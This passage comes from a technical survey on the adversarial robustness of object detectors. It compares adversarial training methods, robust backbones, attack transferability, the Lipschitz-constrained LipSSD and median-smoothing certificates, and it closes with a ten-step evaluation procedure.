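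Later methods used variations of the same idea. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) also keeps the stronger of the two attacks, after finding that attacking the total loss worked no better than attacking the class loss alone. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) introduced CWAT, which clips each loss term so that one very large loss can't dominate, and balances the classes so that, for example, many people in an image don't outweigh a single dog.

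### RobustDet and the size of a step

RobustDet (2022) was designed to avoid the loss of clean accuracy. According to the survey *Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025), it adds a small network to SSD that classifies images as clean or attacked. The detector then uses different convolution kernels for each type.

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, re-tested RobustDet with the released code and weights. They kept the budget at 8/255 and changed only the step size of PGD, from 8/255 to 2/255. RobustDet's paper had reported a score of 41.5 under an attack on the class loss. In the re-test, RobustDet scored 0.7 and an ordinary SSD scored 1.3.

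The earlier tests used steps as large as the whole budget, so each step moved a pixel value from one side of its allowed range towards the other and couldn't make fine adjustments. Li and colleagues found that the added network recognised only large perturbations, so an attack using several small steps got past it. A later design sorts images into clean, weakly attacked and strongly attacked. It still depends on recognising the attack, so testers should also vary the step size and the number of steps when testing this design.

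The table gives mAP on VOC at an IoU threshold of 0.5, under an attack of 20 steps of size 2/255. "Robust backbone" again means a backbone already hardened on ImageNet.

| Training | SSD, clean | SSD, class attack | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, class attack | Faster R-CNN, location attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 1.3 | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 0.7 | – | – | – |
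| Total loss attacked | 54.8 | 20.7 | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 |
| Total loss attacked, robust backbone | 58.2 | 25.2 | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |
| MTD, robust backbone | 58.3 | 25.1 | 70.0 | 30.8 | 51.4 |
| CWAT, robust backbone | 57.4 | 27.7 | 69.0 | 32.2 | 51.7 |

MTD and CWAT held up under the stronger test, but neither clearly beat plain training on the total loss. The conflict between the gradients may be real but matter little in practice. The comparison isn't exact, because Zhang and Wang trained their detectors from scratch, while Li and colleagues started from detectors pretrained on clean images.

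### Start from a robust backbone

The robust backbone made far more difference than the choice of training loss. On Faster R-CNN, it raised the score under the class attack by about 13 points and clean mAP by about 11.

Li and colleagues keep the detector's structure unchanged. They load the robust backbone and train the whole detector on attacked images, with the backbone's learning rate set to a tenth of the usual value. To save time, they use "free" adversarial training, in which each backward pass updates both the weights and the perturbation, so training takes about as long as ordinary training. Full adversarial training with ten PGD steps took 20 times as long and scored 32.4 under the class attack, compared with 32.2 for the free version.

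Their ablations on Faster R-CNN tested the parts of the recipe separately. Swapping in the robust backbone alone raised the score from 19.0 to 29.0. The full recipe reached 32.2, but the same optimiser with the usual learning rate for the backbone reached only 21.2, presumably because fast training overwrote the robust features. Freezing the backbone gave 30.0. With an ordinary backbone, robustness levelled off well below the recipe's, even after ten times as many epochs.

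To compare the effects of backbone and detector design, they trained three detectors on COCO and attacked the class loss with a budget of 4/255. FCOS is a one-stage detector without anchors, and DN-DETR is a variant of DETR. Each cell gives the adversarially trained detector's mAP at 0.5, first on clean images and then on attacked ones.

| Detector | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 | Robust ConvNeXt-T |
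|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 41.2 → 18.6 | 49.3 → 25.5 | 55.4 → 32.4 |
| FCOS | 35.6 → 17.7 | 46.6 → 25.2 | 53.8 → 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 44.8 → 18.4 | 49.1 → 27.7 | 52.0 → 32.0 |

With the robust ResNet-50, the three very different designs were within 2.5 points of one another under attack. Replacing that backbone with ConvNeXt-T, which is also the more robust classifier, added 4 to 7 points. Li and colleagues then moved computation from the detection layers to the backbone, which added about another point at roughly the same speed.

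Small objects are still harder to detect under attack. On the COCO average, Faster R-CNN with ConvNeXt-T fell from 46.8 to 28.7 on large objects and from 19.3 to 7.4 on small ones. Most of the errors the attack caused were missed objects and background mistaken for objects.

These scores are upper limits on robustness. Li and colleagues used 20-step attacks with three losses (class, location and a class-balanced sum). They did not run separate attacks to make objects vanish, fabricate objects or force a chosen wrong label. Segmentation models have lost much of their apparent robustness under longer and more varied attacks, and these detectors might too.

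### Which attacks protect against which others

Winter and colleagues asked which attacks make the best training images. They fine-tuned COCO-trained YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN detectors on attacked VOC images, then tested them on the attacks from their transfer comparison. The table gives mAP for YOLOv3 and then Faster R-CNN. For each detector, they generated the OSFD test images using its own original version.

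| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 50 | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 / 79.3 | 6.0 / 3.4 | 18.1 / 24.9 | 6.6 / 3.4 | 63.7 / 65.7 |
| Clean images | 75.8 / 80.4 | 17.1 / 8.0 | 28.1 / 30.2 | 8.3 / 3.6 | 63.9 / 65.1 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 72.2 / 76.9 | 66.3 / 70.3 | 60.6 / 59.0 | 53.0 / 38.0 | 66.8 / 70.0 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7 / 74.9 | 66.8 / 68.6 | 66.0 / 64.5 | 49.4 / 33.7 | 64.7 / 67.5 |
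| OSFD | 73.5 / 74.5 | 65.1 / 65.5 | 53.5 / 51.5 | 69.1 / 67.4 | 65.4 / 68.0 |
| Phantom Sponges | 74.1 / 78.1 | 35.4 / 19.5 | 36.2 / 33.9 | 27.3 / 7.9 | 73.0 / 75.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 / 74.3 | 69.6 / 68.8 | 64.8 / 62.1 | 68.9 / 65.8 | 67.4 / 68.6 |

Training on OSFD, which distorts features, also protected well against CAA, which forces wrong labels. Training on either mislabelling attack still left the detectors quite vulnerable to OSFD, especially Faster R-CNN. Training on Phantom Sponges gave little protection against other attacks, probably because every training image carried the same pattern.

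Detectors trained on OSFD images were still weak against the strongest version of EBAD. Replacing a quarter of the OSFD images with EBAD images raised the score against that attack by about 11 points on both detectors and lowered the score against OSFD by at most 1.6 points. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the attacks' different targets, since OSFD disturbs boxes as well as labels while EBAD concentrates on labels. Mixing OSFD with CAA, another mislabelling attack, helped less against EBAD.

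Fine-tuning on the mixture lowered clean mAP by 2.8 points on YOLOv3 and 6.1 on Faster R-CNN, compared with fine-tuning on clean images. Winter and colleagues recommend attacking every training image, and their YOLOv3 results support this. When only a quarter of the images were attacked with CAA, clean mAP was 2 points higher, but the score against OSFD fell from 53.0 to 23.0. The results for Faster R-CNN trained on OSFD support the recommendation less strongly. Attacking a quarter of the images gave 3.3 points more on clean images and 4.2 more against EBAD, but 9.4 fewer against OSFD.

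### Why the attack has to be made afresh

The perturbations in that experiment's test images were all computed on the original detectors. An attacker with access to the hardened model would compute new gradients on it, so the high scores in the table show resistance only to those older perturbations.

The experiment shows signs of this problem. Fine-tuning YOLOv3 on clean images raised its score against EBAD at ε = 10 from 22.0 to 48.7, although nothing in that training would make it more robust to attacks. Winter and colleagues attribute the gain to a better match between training and test data. Another explanation is that fine-tuning changed the weights, which made perturbations built for the old weights less effective. After training on OSFD, YOLOv3 scored 73.6 on the same EBAD images and 73.5 on clean ones, so those images were practically no longer adversarial.

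The comparison is still useful for choosing training images and for testing a system whose attackers can only transfer perturbations from a public model. It can't support a claim of white-box robustness. But old images are worth keeping in the test, because an old perturbation damaged the fine-tuned SAM 3 more than a new one did.

A fair test also needs a separate attack for each goal. Faster R-CNN with a robust backbone scored 51.8 under the location attack but 32.2 under the class attack, so reporting only the first figure would overstate its robustness. The transformer detector DETA likewise looked fairly robust under the general AFOG attack but not under its vanishing version.

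### LipSSD: limiting how fast the scores can change

Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, build resistance into the network instead of training on attacked images. They replace the layers of SSD with versions that can't enlarge a difference between two inputs, as measured by the l2 norm. If layer $i$ enlarges a difference by at most a factor $l_i$, the whole chain satisfies

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 \le \Big(\prod_i l_i\Big)\,\|\delta\|_2$$

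Nearly all the factors are 1, but one pooling layer with overlapping windows has a factor of 3, which loosens the bound for everything after it.

This limits how far the class scores can move, but it doesn't guarantee that the final detections will stay the same. Lébé and colleagues leave the layers that predict box coordinates unconstrained, so a small change to the image could in principle still move a box a long way. They also leave thresholding and NMS unchanged. They state that LipSSD is not a certified detector, and their evidence for its robustness comes from testing it with attacks.

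The table gives mAP on VOC. SLipSSD is a looser version that allows a larger Lipschitz constant in return for better clean accuracy. The last three columns are for TOG attacks.

| Model | l2 budget | Clean | Class loss | Location loss | DAG | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 3 | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| SLipSSD | 3 | 65.1 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 7.0 | 19.5 | 24.1 | 40.0 |
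| LipSSD | 3 | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 25.7 | 37.4 | 41.4 | 52.0 |
| SLipSSD | 5 | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 8.3 | 13.6 |
| SSD with MTD | 5 | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 33.1 | 32.6 | 38.4 |
| SLipSSD with MTD | 5 | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 34.7 | 36.2 | 53.7 |

At a budget of 5, adversarial training alone (plain SSD with MTD) did much better than SLipSSD alone, with almost the same clean accuracy. Combining them raised the score on all four attacks not used in training, by up to 15 points, and lowered it slightly on the two that were. But an attacker would pick the most damaging attack, and plain SSD with MTD had a slightly higher worst-case score than the combination (15.1 against 13.2).

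The budgets are small. An l2 norm of 3, spread evenly over a 300 × 300 colour image, changes each value by about 1.5 grey levels, less than a fifth of the 8 levels that 8/255 allows.

On KITTI driving images, LipSSD's clean mAP was only 3 points below SSD's, and it scored 65.3 under the class attack, compared with 22.9 for SSD. On LARD, a set of runway images, its clean accuracy nearly matched SSD's, but its score fell from 94.8 to 20.3 under the location attack. Both tests used a budget of 1, which is about a seventh of a grey level per value on their 1,024 × 1,024 pixel images.

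The constraint adds no computation when the detector runs, but it roughly doubles training time. It also rules out ordinary pre-trained backbones, which may explain the lower clean accuracy on VOC.

### Certificates by median smoothing

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, introduced a certificate that works with an existing detector and needs no retraining. Like randomised smoothing for segmentation, it runs the model on many noisy copies of the image. A vote works for labels but not for box coordinates, which are numbers, so the method takes a median:

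1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and run the detector on each.
2. Put the boxes from each run in a fixed order, so that "left edge of the first box" refers to a comparable number every time.
3. Report the median of each coordinate over all the runs.
4. Read off one lower and one upper percentile of the same numbers. The median on any attacked image within the budget must lie between them.

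If $h_p(x)$ is the value below which a share $p$ of the noisy results fall, the guarantee for every perturbation δ with an l2 norm of at most ε is

$$h_{\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma)}(x)\;\le\;h_{1/2}(x+\delta)\;\le\;h_{\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)}(x)$$

Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, the limits are the 34th and 66th percentiles. Estimating them from a finite number of runs requires setting them slightly further apart to allow for sampling error. The median is a better choice than an average because a few extreme results can shift an average a long way.

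The bounds on boxes are loose for two reasons. First, the method bounds each coordinate separately, so the certificate must cover the case where all four edges move in the worst direction together. If each edge of a 100 × 100 box can move by 15 pixels, the worst case is a 70 × 70 box, with an IoU of 0.49. The certificate then fails at a threshold of 0.5, even if no real perturbation could move all four edges at once.

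Second, when the detector misses a box, every later box moves up one place in the order. Say an image contains two dogs with left edges at 50 and 300, and the detector misses the first dog in 40% of the noisy copies. The "first box" then starts at 50 in 60% of the copies and at 300 in the rest. The median is 50, but the 66th percentile is 300, so the guaranteed range covers most of the scene.

The method is also slow. Lébé and colleagues report that Chiang and colleagues ran the detector 2,000 times for one smoothed detection, which would take 20 seconds at 10 milliseconds per run. Other certificates cover much narrower cases, such as detectors for a single object or a modified YOLOv2 that finds runways in crops of 128 × 128 pixels.

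### A test procedure

1. **Fix the system.** Obtain the final weights, score threshold, NMS settings and image resizing, and reproduce the published clean score.
2. **Check the attack code.** Run it on an ordinary detector of the same design, as with segmentation.
3. **Include the whole defence in the gradient.** This applies to any network that filters the image, judges whether it is an attack or switches kernels.
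4. **Attack each loss separately.** Use the class loss, the location loss, the objectness loss if there is one, and their sum. Try step sizes of ε/10, ε/4, ε/2 and ε, starting with at least 20 steps, and double the number until the scores stop falling.
5. **Attack each goal separately.** Run vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling attacks against the final model. If delay matters, add an attack that floods NMS or the tracker.
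6. **Try attacks that don't use the model's gradients.** For a detector, good sources of perturbations are the undefended version and other detectors with the same backbone.
7. **Combine the results.** For each goal, keep the most damaging version of every image and compute the scores on that set.
8. **Compare with a simple baseline.** Train the same detector on attacked images with the total loss and a robust backbone. A new defence has to beat this baseline, at a similar clean score, to show that its extra parts help.
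9. **Report the failures that matter.** Give mAP, AP-loc and CSR for each goal, the missed and phantom objects per image at the deployed threshold, and the results by object size.
10. **Keep certificates separate.** Besides the norm and radius, state the IoU threshold and whether the guarantee covers the boxes, the labels or both.
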